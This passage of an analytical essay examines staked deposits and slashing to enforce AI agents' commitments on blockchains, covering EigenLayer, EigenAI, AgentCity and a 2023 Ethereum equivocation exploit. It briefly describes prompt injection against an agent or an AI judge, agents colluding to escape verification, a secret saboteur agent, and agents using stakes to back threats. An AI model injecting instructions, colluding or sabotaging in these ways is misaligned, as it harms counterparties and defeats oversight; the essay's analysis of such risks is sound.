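| Silent non-performance | X logs in at 14:00 and nothing responds. | No |
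| Poor performance | The cluster runs at half the promised speed. | No |
| False statement of fact | The agent signs that the cluster has 100 processors, but it has 60. | No |
| Promise against an unsigned act | The company promises X exclusive use and runs its own jobs during the session. | No |

In the second case, someone has to decide whether "the big machine" is cluster-7 and whether "yours" means "only yours". A language model could probably do this well, but the penalty would then depend on the model's interpretation.

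The last case becomes provable if the act needs a signature. If an agent promises not to sell certain tokens before December, it must sign a ledger transaction to sell them, and a contract can compare that transaction with the promise. The company, however, can run a job on its own machines without signing anything.

Requiring more signatures doesn't solve silent non-performance. The contract could keep the deposit unless the company produced a receipt signed by X. But then X could use the cluster, withhold the receipt and demand $1,000 for it. Without a receipt, the contract can't distinguish a company that delivered nothing from a buyer who refuses to sign.

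### Telling everyone the same lie

The pseudonymous developer ZmnSCPxj responded to Jeremy Rubin's proposal with an example. A group of signers runs a sidechain, a separate ledger whose coins represent bitcoins, and one signer approves a block that creates coins from nothing. The bond deters that signer from later signing a different block and denying the first. But if it stands by the false block, the sidechain stops and the users lose their money. If the signer has already moved its own coins out, it loses nothing, because it hasn't contradicted itself and so keeps its bond. Rubin replied that bonds punish a signer for changing its answer, not for giving a wrong one.

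A bond like this can even discourage honesty, because an oracle that signs the wrong temperature by mistake can't correct it without losing the bond. Rubin mentioned a variant in which three keys together control the deposit. The signer uses the first key until it contradicts itself, which exposes that key, then moves to the second and the third. Rubin didn't know what this might be good for, but ZmnSCPxj suggested in the same thread that it would let a signer correct an honest mistake. The variant would also let the cluster company sell two sessions twice and lose its deposit only after a third double sale.

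### Why validators rarely need to change a vote

A validator's vote has only a few fields, and the protocol fixes what can go in them. A validator can vote differently in the next round, which is a new context, so it has no honest reason to sign two different votes in the same context. (Amnesia attacks on Cosmos networks exploit this freedom to switch between rounds.) A validator has also finished its job once it has signed and sent the vote, whereas the company still has to fulfil its commitment to X after making it.

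Blockchains can even penalize validators for not voting, because the ledger shows which votes are missing. These penalties are usually small. Of the 79 networks for which Alston and colleagues give a downtime penalty as a percentage of stake, 65 charge 0.25% or less. Alston and colleagues compare a double-signer to an employee found in a secure area without permission, and an offline validator to an employee who doesn't turn up for work. Neither double-signing nor being offline proves bad intent, but double-signing is more suspicious.

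### Releases and conditions

An agent can have good reasons to sign a second commitment. Suppose X asks at 10:00 to move its session to the next day, and the company sells the original hours to Y. The company hasn't cheated anyone, but its two commitments would fail the conflict check, and X could collect $500.

Version numbers let the agent correct an offer to the same buyer, but they don't solve this problem. If a higher number could also cancel a promise to another buyer, the company could take the session from X just by signing number 419 for Y, which would make X's exclusive right worthless.

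The contract needs evidence that X agreed. X's agent can sign a release that names commitment 418, and the company can copy that release into Y's commitment. The conflict check must then ignore any pair of commitments in which the later one contains a valid release of the earlier one.

The release has to be inside Y's commitment. If the company could produce the release afterwards, it could sell the session twice, wait for X to find out, and then buy a backdated release from X for $600. X would earn more than the $500 from the contract, and Y would get nothing. Requiring the release inside Y's commitment prevents this, because Y already holds the commitment by the time X finds out, and the company can't add anything to it. The company also can't use one release to sell the same hours to both Y and Z, because those two commitments would still conflict.

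Conditional promises are harder to check for conflict. The company might promise the session to X if electricity costs less than $80 per megawatt-hour that day, and to Y otherwise. Only one of these promises can apply, and the contract can confirm this if both state the same price index and threshold in fixed fields. It can't do so for a condition like "unless something urgent comes up". Even when the conditions are in fixed fields, the contract needs that day's electricity price to determine which buyer was owed the session.

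### Data feeds

An oracle could sign the electricity price or report whether the cluster answered a test connection at 14:00. Whoever runs the oracle then decides whether the company loses its deposit. Eigen Labs, which developed EigenLayer, gives the example of a feed that reports one bitcoin as worth one dollar. Anyone can see that this is wrong, but a program on the ledger has nothing to compare it with.

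Using several reporters protects against a single error. In its white paper for the EIGEN token, Eigen Labs describes two common ways to keep reporters honest and considers both unsafe. One is to slash whoever disagrees with the majority, but a dishonest majority could slash a reporter who told the truth. The other is to let a committee decide, but a dishonest committee could slash anyone.

Rubin suggested paying only the signers who agree with the majority. This rewards them for predicting what the others will say, which is usually, but not always, the truth. It also doesn't protect against shared mistakes. If nine out of ten signers reach the cluster through the same internet provider and that provider fails, they will report that the cluster was down, and the company will lose its deposit even though the provider was at fault.

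The company can also bribe a majority of the reporters, and would gain whenever the bribes cost less than the penalty. Its promise is therefore only as reliable as the reporters, who may need stakes or reputations of their own to keep them honest. Feeds also work better for facts that many people can check, such as the price of electricity, than for how slowly X's job ran, which perhaps only X saw.

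### Running the model again

If a promise concerns a computation, other people can check it by repeating the computation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking that a provider ran the language model a client asked for, and not a cheaper one. Repeating a request doesn't normally settle this, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the answer. EigenAI fixes the type of chip, the software versions and the random seed, so that the same request always produces exactly the same output.

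A dispute then works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model, signs a receipt with fingerprints of the request and the output, and publishes both in encrypted form.
2. Anyone may challenge the result within a set period.
3. The system draws a committee of checkers, weighted by stake, who repeat the request inside secure hardware that can decrypt the data.
4. Each checker votes on whether the two outputs are identical. The result stands if at least two thirds say yes. Otherwise the provider loses stake, and the output that most of the committee obtained replaces the provider's.

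One honest checker is enough to detect a false result, but punishing the provider requires a vote. Alves and colleagues assume that honest checkers hold at least two thirds of the stake. On a committee of nine equal members, a provider needs six votes to avoid being slashed, so four dishonest checkers could get an honest provider slashed, while a cheating provider would have to bribe six to escape punishment.

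The method adds little computation because checkers repeat only the requests that somebody disputes or audits. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a committee, but Alves and colleagues estimate that proving one pass through a large model takes minutes to hours. AgentChain also settles disputes without a vote, because the ledger itself checks the last step in dispute. A promise to run a calculation correctly can therefore remain self-enforcing under AgentChain, but depends on the committee under EigenAI.

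Neither system can check whether the output was any good. Staking Rewards' *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation*, an article from an industry events site, similarly argues that trading agents can be perfectly reproducible and still make terrible financial decisions.

### Reviewers

If a dispute is about quality, somebody has to look at the work. In bond-and-challenge arbitration, people such as AgentBond's three reviewers decide by majority. The client may also have to post a bond to discourage frivolous complaints. Another developer in AgentBond's Ethereum forum thread proposes a tribunal of three evaluators with 48 hours to reach a verdict.

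Such reviewers would notice a missing report, but might not notice a subtly wrong one. They are also cheap to bribe. To save a $2,000 deposit, the cluster company could pay two reviewers up to $1,000 each, and a client who stood to receive the deposit could make them the same offer. Reviewers could post stakes too, but proving that a reviewer judged dishonestly is much harder than proving that an agent sold the same hour twice. The contract carries out the verdict automatically, but the promise is no longer self-enforcing because it depends on the reviewers' judgment.

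An AI model could act as the judge. EigenCloud's *EigenVerify Overview*, which describes a dispute service built on EigenLayer, lists AI-assisted decisions as a planned option for complex cases. If the judge ran on a system like EigenAI, checkers could confirm that the model gave the published verdict, but not that the verdict was fair. Either side might also hide instructions to the judge in the evidence it submitted.

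### EigenLayer's forked token

Eigen Labs sorts faults into three groups according to who can recognize them:

- **Provable on the ledger.** These include double-signing and wrong results from a program that always gives the same output for the same input.
- **Intersubjective.** Any two reasonable, attentive people would agree that the fault occurred, but a ledger program can't easily prove it. People can check some of these faults later, such as a false price. They can recognize others, such as censorship, only if they were watching at the time.
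- **Visible only to the victim.** Suppose several computers each store part of a secret and work together to reveal it early. The owner knows that it leaked, but outsiders can't tell whether the owner leaked it.

X's failed login belongs to the second group only if other people were also testing the connection at 14:00. Otherwise it belongs to the third group, for which Eigen Labs offers no penalty.

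EIGEN is meant for the second group. Suppose the workers behind a price feed have staked EIGEN and report that a bitcoin is worth one dollar. A challenger can create a new version of the token that leaves out the workers' stakes, but must burn some of its own tokens to do it. Other holders can exchange their old tokens for new ones. If people treat the new version as the real EIGEN, the workers' tokens become worthless and the challenger gets its burned tokens back in the new version. If people ignore it, the challenger loses the tokens it burned. This resembles restarting a blockchain without the attackers' stake, except that only the token splits and Ethereum is unaffected.

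Asking everyone to investigate a complaint takes a lot of effort, so each challenge must slash a minimum share of all the tokens. If a challenge slashes 1%, each remaining token should gain about 1% in value, which compensates its holder for the work. The minimum also rules out small disputes. If all EIGEN were worth $500 million and the minimum were 1%, a challenge would have to slash at least $5 million, so X couldn't use it to claim a $2,000 deposit.

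Everyone who might accept the token has a say in the decision. Eigen Labs argues that this makes the decision nearly impossible to capture, because newcomers can always join the honest version. In practice, a few exchanges and large holders might make it. The first version of the design also relies on a governance body that chooses which fork ordinary EIGEN represents, and on a security council that could release stakes without the usual delay. Eigen Labs acknowledges both weaknesses in the white paper and describes later versions meant to remove them.

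People may also honestly disagree, and both versions could then survive. Eigen Labs calls this "intersubjective collapse" and tells services to define misconduct unambiguously in advance. A promise of "good service" would be too vague. Even with clear rules, this is social slashing, and the promise is enforced only if enough people bother to act.

### Has anyone used it?

CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported that the forking system was unfinished when Eigen Labs announced the token. Ordinary slashing went live on EigenLayer's main network on 17 April 2025. According to EigenCloud's *Slashing on Mainnet is Coming Soon*, each service sets its own conditions, and the people who run its software choose whether to accept them. Chaos Labs' risk analysis, *EigenLayer*, explains that the service itself triggers the penalty. Unless the service ties that power to a proof or an outside judge, it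 both makes the accusation and decides the case.

Not all services started using slashing when it became available. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* reported that mev-commit, a protocol already connected to EigenLayer, would not enable slashing there for the time being. EigenCloud's undated overview describes EigenVerify as a private preview for selected customers, with wider access planned for late in the third quarter of 2025. EigenVerify was to start with disputes that checkers can settle by rerunning the work, and add the other kinds over time.

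An Eigen Labs engineer compared slashing for AI agents to the insurance that protects bank deposits. Staking Rewards objected that the public documentation didn't define what would trigger a penalty, how much it would cover or who would settle disputes.

There seems to be no public report of anyone forking EIGEN to punish a fault, or of an AI agent's operator losing a stake over a broken promise that signatures couldn't prove. The Cosmos Hub's vote on Neutron is a precedent for letting people decide on a penalty, but it concerned double-signing, which the signatures had already proved.

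### When an agent should break a promise

Breaking a promise is sometimes the right decision, which would be a problem even for a perfect judge. Alston and colleagues argue that agents need discretion because nobody can foresee every situation they will face, and strict rules can lead to worse decisions than judgement does. Afterwards, it is often hard to tell whether an agent broke a rule or used its judgement properly. Companies rely on managers to decide case by case whom to reward or dismiss, but blockchains have no managers, so they must define their penalties in advance.

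Suppose the cluster's cooling system starts to fail at 13:50 on 12 November. The agent can run X's job and risk ruining the machines, or cancel the session and refund the $300. Cancelling is sensible, but a contract that slashed the company for every missed session would penalize cancelling as if the company had given the hours to somebody else. If the operator had told the agent to avoid penalties above all else, the agent might run the job and destroy the cluster.

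Alston and colleagues still expect agents to need penalties, both in their own objectives and as shared automatic penalties that everyone knows in advance. They give the example of an agent that finds a very profitable bet on falling prices. The bet might damage its owner's other investments or break the law, so an agent that pursues only profit needs something to restrain it. They also want these penalties to leave room for discretion, but say they don't yet know how best to recognize discretion on a blockchain.

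One reply is to penalize only acts that never call for discretion. The cluster agent could still set prices, choose its buyers and cancel a session when the cooling fails, but it could not sign a second exclusive commitment for the same hour without the first buyer's release. In most cases where it had an honest reason to do so, it could use a temporary hold, a release or a simple condition instead. A cooling failure does not justify also promising the hour to Y. A fixed penalty suits this narrow rule for the same reason it suits validators' votes.

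But X is paying for a working cluster at 14:00, and the rule covers only a small part of that. The company could still let Y use the cluster then under an unsigned agreement. Y could insist on a staked commitment, but has little reason to if the price is low and the machines work.

X can reduce some of the remaining risk without a judge. Instead of paying $300 in advance, X could pay $2.50 for each minute the cluster works, and stop paying if it fails or runs too slowly. X would then lose very little on a bad session, and nobody would have to decide whose fault it was. X might still miss a deadline, though, and signatures couldn't prove how much X lost as a result.

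## How large must an agent's stake be, and who loses it?

Suppose a shortage of computing power raises the price of the cluster's session to $5,000. The company has already sold the session to X and could earn another $5,000 by selling the same session to Y. The company has staked $10,000, and there is an 80% chance that someone submits the two conflicting commitments in time. Assume for now that the contract burns the whole stake and that the company keeps Y's money even if it is caught.

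Call the gain *g*, the probability of detection *p* and the stake *S*. The company gains *g* for certain and loses *S* with probability *p*, so cheating doesn't pay if

*pS* > *g*, or equivalently *S* > *g*/*p*

The expected loss is 80% of $10,000, or $8,000, so the second sale leaves the company $3,000 worse off on average. Any stake above $6,250 would be enough.

But if the company sells the session to two extra buyers, it gains $10,000. The expected loss would still be $8,000 if the chance of detection stayed at 80%, but a third buyer makes detection more likely. If buyers report independently, an 80% chance that both of two buyers report means that each reports about 89% of the time, and the chance that at least two of three report is about 97%. The expected loss then rises to about $9,690, still less than the gain. With three extra sales, the company makes a profit even if it is certain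 to be caught.

The same problem arises when one deposit backs many sessions. If the company sells 40 sessions twice before anyone finds the first conflict, it gains $200,000 and risks $10,000. Buyers can see the deposit on the ledger, but not how many other promises it backs. The company could post a separate deposit for each session, though this wouldn't limit how many times it sells each one.

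### Refunds and self-reporting

*ECO/CPO-DAG* also works out the condition for cases where an offender who is caught loses the gain. If the company must refund Y when it is caught, it keeps the $5,000 only 20% of the time. The condition becomes *pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*, so a stake above $1,250 is enough. The paper recommends planning for the offender to keep the gain unless something actually takes it back.

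The deposit contract could ensure a refund by holding Y's payment until the challenge period ends. The payment then works like another $5,000 of stake. At 5% annual interest, waiting a week for the payment costs the company about $5.

Rewards for reporting have the opposite effect. Suppose the contract pays half the stake to whoever submits the evidence. When the company sees that X and Y are about to compare their commitments, it can report itself from another account and recover $5,000. Its expected loss falls to 80% of $5,000, or $4,000, so even one extra sale is profitable. The company has to notice the danger in time, though. If it reported itself after every double sale, it would lose $5,000 of its stake each time, as much as the sale earned.

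The stake needed to deter one extra sale depends heavily on detection:

| | 10% detected | 50% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the payment | $50,000 | $10,000 | $6,250 |
| Company refunds it if caught | $45,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| Company keeps it and can recover half the stake | $100,000 | $20,000 | $12,500 |

A smaller reward is much safer. With a 10% reward and 80% detection, the stake has to exceed $6,944, only slightly more than with no reward.

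### Innocent sellers and unusual temptations

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) replaces the probability of detection with a "detection gap", which compares the evidence produced by cheating with the evidence produced by following the rules. This matters when honest participants can also be punished. Suppose a panel judges whether the cluster worked properly, and convicts 80% of dishonest sellers but also 30% of honest ones. Cheating raises the risk of punishment by only 50 percentage points, so deterring a $5,000 gain takes a stake of $10,000, instead of the $6,250 that would be enough if the panel never convicted honest sellers. An honest seller would lose $3,000 per session on average and probably stop selling.

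A seller whose signing guard works rarely signs two conflicting commitments, so it is rarely convicted of equivocation. The detection gap is therefore close to the full probability of detection. This is a good reason to limit large automatic penalties to equivocation.

The framework divides the temptation in each situation by the detection gap and takes the highest result, because a stake that usually deters cheating may fail in unusual situations. Suppose a buyer facing a deadline offers $20,000 for the session and agrees to keep the purchase secret, which reduces detection to 40%. The company would need a stake of more than $50,000. A buyer who knows only the usual price can't tell whether the stake is large enough.

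### What it costs to lock up the money

An honest company loses only the interest on its stake. At 5% a year, locking up $10,000 for 21 days costs about $29, or 0.6% of the price of a $5,000 session. Another week would cost less than $10 and might give buyers time to find more conflicts.

Poor detection makes staking expensive. If buyers catch only 10% of double sales, the company needs to lock up $50,000, which costs $144 in interest over 21 days. A small company may not have $50,000, even if it could easily afford the interest.

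If the company stakes $10,000 worth of ETH and the price of ETH then falls by more than 37.5%, the stake is worth less than the $6,250 needed to deter one extra sale. Staking a currency tied to the dollar avoids this, but the buyers then depend on whoever issues it.

### A $25 million gain and a penalty of 1 ETH

The only known case of an Ethereum validator double-signing for profit happened in April 2023. The victims were "sandwich" bots, programs that look for large purchases waiting to enter a block, buy the same token first, and sell after the large purchase pushes up the price. The bots send their trades to specialists who assemble blocks. An intermediary called a relay hides each block's contents until the validator proposing it has signed the header, so that the validator can't steal the trades.

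Flashbots, which maintained the relay software, describes the attack in a post-mortem. The attacker registered a validator on 16 March, less than three weeks before the attack, and used bait transactions to attract the bots. When the validator's turn came, it signed a header with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. Other nodes rejected the block, but the relay revealed its contents anyway. The attacker then signed a second block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. Because the first block was invalid, the second had no competition.

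Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million, while prosecutors put it at $25 million. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* reports that the penalty was 1 ETH, or about $1,800. By the prosecutors' figure, the gain was nearly 14,000 times the penalty. Even losing the validator's whole 32 ETH stake, worth about $58,000, would not have deterred the attack.

Blocking the attacker's gain was a better solution than a larger penalty because, as with cluster tokens, it works however much the attacker stands to gain. Within five hours of the first public report, relays began installing a patch that withholds a block's contents unless the relay has successfully published the block. Two weeks later, *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) analysed this type of attack. A reply in the forum thread *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?*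 describes a design in which validators refuse to vote for a block if they have seen its proposer equivocate. The offender would lose its stake and gain nothing, provided the validators saw both signatures in time.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and money laundering offences in May 2024. The defence argued that economic incentives govern behaviour on Ethereum and that the brothers had made no promise to the victims. The jury couldn't reach a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

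Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, and her decision provides for the case to be closed. She found that prosecutors had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. The bait transactions contained no promise to the bots. The relay didn't check the two fields set to zero, so those fields couldn't have influenced what it did.

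Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the brothers had acted morally or committed crimes that prosecutors hadn't charged.

The ruling is a reason not to count on criminal law to make up for a small stake. But the cluster company's buyers would have a stronger case than the bots. Y paid because the company had signed a promise of exclusive use, and the commitment includes a fingerprint of the agreed terms.

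### AgentCity's stake requirement

*AgentCity* adds a slashing rate to the condition because its contracts may take only part of a stake. The required stake is the gain divided by both the probability of detection and the share slashed. An agent that could take the full value of a $100,000 mission must stake $376,259 if the probability of detection is 80.5% and the contract slashes 33% of the stake.

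Slashing the whole stake would deter the agent equally well with about $124,000 locked up, because the agent would lose the same amount. Partial slashing mainly ties up more money, though it leaves something to slash if the agent offends again.

The detection figure comes from a model in which three agents do the same task and at least two must agree on the result. The model makes these assumptions:

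- Each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing subtly manipulated output.
- Honest agents notice manipulation independently of one another.
- Each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude.
- If two or more collude, they outvote the honest agents and escape detection.

The chance that at least one honest agent notices is 87.5% with three honest agents and 75% with two. Weighted by the likelihood of each case, the average is 80.5%.

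The paper says that the parameters behind the 12% figure are assumed, not measured. They imply that a registration deposit worth $2.50 reduces the share of agents willing to collude from 90% to 12%, which is hard to believe. Changing one assumption at a time gives these stakes for the $100,000 mission:

| Assumption | Required stake |
|---|---|
| Standard case | $376,259 |
| Each honest agent notices manipulation 33% of the time | $480,887 |
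| Each notices it 67% of the time | $334,690 |
| All honest agents make the same judgement | $631,145 |
| Agents need twice the registration deposit to be equally discouraged | $509,119 |

The fourth row may be close to reality if all three agents use the same language model, since they would tend to miss the same errors.

More seriously, the average hides cases in which no stake would deter cheating, because two colluding agents who know about each other face no risk of detection. In the model, the chance of two or more colluders is only 4%, but cheating is safest in those cases. AgentCity acknowledges that no finite stake can deter an attack that its checks never detect.

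AgentCity's prototype uses much smaller stakes. The smallest task stake, worth 38 cents, would deter only gains below about 10 cents. The paper presents these stakes as illustrations and recommends stakes of three times the calculated minimum for real use.

Locking up $376,259 for a day costs about $103 at 10% a year, while running the language model costs a dollar or less. AgentCity concludes that only operators with cheap capital could take on such missions, and suggests letting small operators pool their stakes.

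### Burn the stake or pay the victims?

Paying the stake to victims gives buyers a reason to cause the offence as well as to report it, though it seems fairer than burning the stake. Under the cluster contract, each buyer named in the evidence receives a quarter of the stake, or $2,500. The agent signs before the buyer pays, so an attacker who controls two buyer accounts could use prompt injection to obtain two conflicting commitments and collect $5,000 without paying for either session.

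Requiring payment first wouldn't help if the contract refunds both payments and adds compensation. A safer arrangement would refund the buyers' money, pay a small reward to whoever reports the conflict, and either burn the rest of the stake or send it to a common fund that the company can't draw on. Victims whose losses exceed the refund would need insurance or a court. AgentCity splits slashed stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool.

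Contract law limits how large an agreed penalty can be. US courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. They reject an unreasonably large sum as a penalty. English courts used to ask whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), they have asked whether it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In a case decided alongside it, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss.

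The stake needed for deterrence depends on the offender's gain, not the victim's loss, and rises as detection becomes less likely. Suppose a double sale makes Y spend an extra $1,500 on another cluster. A $10,000 stake might be necessary to deter double sales but would be hard to defend as an estimate of Y's loss. The English test is more likely to allow a stake of that size, since buyers have a legitimate interest in being able to rely on exclusive sales.

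Burning is harder to defend as compensation because Y receives nothing, but it is also harder to reverse. The contract takes the money without waiting for a court, so the company would have to sue to get it back. If the money had gone to buyers, a court could order them to return it, but nobody holds burned coins.

### Whose money is it?

The operator usually owns the stake, and the agent has no wealth of its own. The penalty therefore works by influencing the people who choose the model, write its instructions and install the signing guard. AgentCity likewise links every agent to a responsible human, who bears its penalties.

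The agent's instructions may still leave out the penalty. If the company tells the agent only to maximize sales revenue, the agent would count a second sale as a $5,000 gain. The company has to build the rule into the guard or tell the agent what a violation would cost. If the company rents its agent from a software supplier, the supplier may control the guard while the company owns the stake. Their contract should then make the supplier pay when the guard fails.

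Economists call people who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Collecting the stake in advance largely solves this problem, but not when the operator is about to go bankrupt. Suppose the cluster company owes more than it owns. Its deposit would go to creditors anyway, so its owners lose nothing if the contract burns it. If they can withdraw Y's $5,000 before the company fails, they gain from the second sale.

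If outside backers delegated $9,000 of the $10,000 stake, the company's own expected loss is only $800, though the stake still looks adequate to Y. Backers might watch the company closely or withdraw their support after an offence, but the penalty falls mostly on people who didn't control the agent. Cosmos delegators are likewise penalized for validators they don't control. Buyers should count only the operator's own share unless they trust the backers to supervise the operator.

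An insurer that repaid the whole penalty would remove the deterrent. Insurance that covers only accidents is more useful, but conflicting signatures look the same whether the operator was careless or dishonest. The insurer could require an independently managed guard against conflicting signatures, inspect its records after a claim, and leave the operator to pay part of the loss. If 80% of violations are detected and one extra sale earns $5,000, the operator would have to bear more than $6,250 of the loss itself to be deterred.

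There is a good case for making the operator lose the stake even when an attacker hijacked its agent and caused the second signature. The counterparty is innocent, the operator can install a guard against double-signing, and every dishonest operator would claim to have been hacked if that were a defence. An operator that took every reasonable precaution may still be hacked through a flaw in someone else's software. It could then recover the money from its insurer or supplier without delaying the penalty.

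A company can abandon a punished agent and register another, but the new one needs its own stake. AgentCity suggests a registration deposit of 10% of a mission's value, so ten false identities on a $100,000 mission would tie up $100,000. Operators can get the deposit back when they leave, even if they were dishonest, so its real cost may be only the interest, about $14 a day on $100,000 at 5% a year. The deposit limits how many identities an attacker with little money can create, but does less to stop a wealthy one, who can recover the capital and use it again.

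### Do language-model agents respond to penalties?

A stake could also change an agent's own decisions if the agent considers it. There is some evidence that rules backed by penalties help. AgentCity describes a 2025 experiment in which Dante repeated economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, using five language-model agents. The agents reached 100% efficiency when they could make agreements and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. Human participants in Ostrom's experiments reached 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions, compared with 37% without communication.

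*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation instead of fines. Five agents negotiated a series of projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the others gave every participant a trust score, and these scores carried over to the next negotiation.

The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. But trust scores improved their results only when the researchers told them explicitly how to use the scores, which raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points. An agent that knows about a stake may similarly fail to take it into account.

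Some agents also accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. In tests without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini reached an agreement 99.5% of the time with its reasoning mode off, but about two thirds of its negotiations ended with someone accepting less than their own minimum. With reasoning on, about 15% did. The deterrence condition assumes that the decision-maker compares the gain with the expected loss, but these agents often failed at the simpler task of comparing a deal with their own minimum.

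Neither experiment appears to have used real collateral. Sarker and colleagues' agents had scores instead of money, and only trust carried over between negotiations. Dante's experiment tested sanctions inside a game, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with an operator's $10,000 at risk. For now, a guard that refuses the second signature is safer than relying on the penalty to deter the model.

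### Stakes that back threats

Hammond and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that agents that can bind themselves can use that power to make threats as well as promises. People often don't believe a threat because carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. But if an agent would lose its stake by backing down, backing down can hurt it more than carrying out the threat.

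Suppose a session costs the company $3,000 to run and is worth $9,000 to Y. Any price between the two would benefit both. The company's agent signs a commitment not to sell for less than $8,000 and stakes $10,000 on it. Y now has to pay $8,000 or go without, because the company would lose its stake if it sold for less. A contract could enforce the commitment by comparing it with a signed sale at a lower price.

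Y's agent can do the same by staking $10,000 on a promise to pay no more than $4,000. If the two agents sign at the same moment, neither can accept the other's price without losing its stake. The cluster stands idle, and they lose a deal that would have made them $6,000 better off in total.
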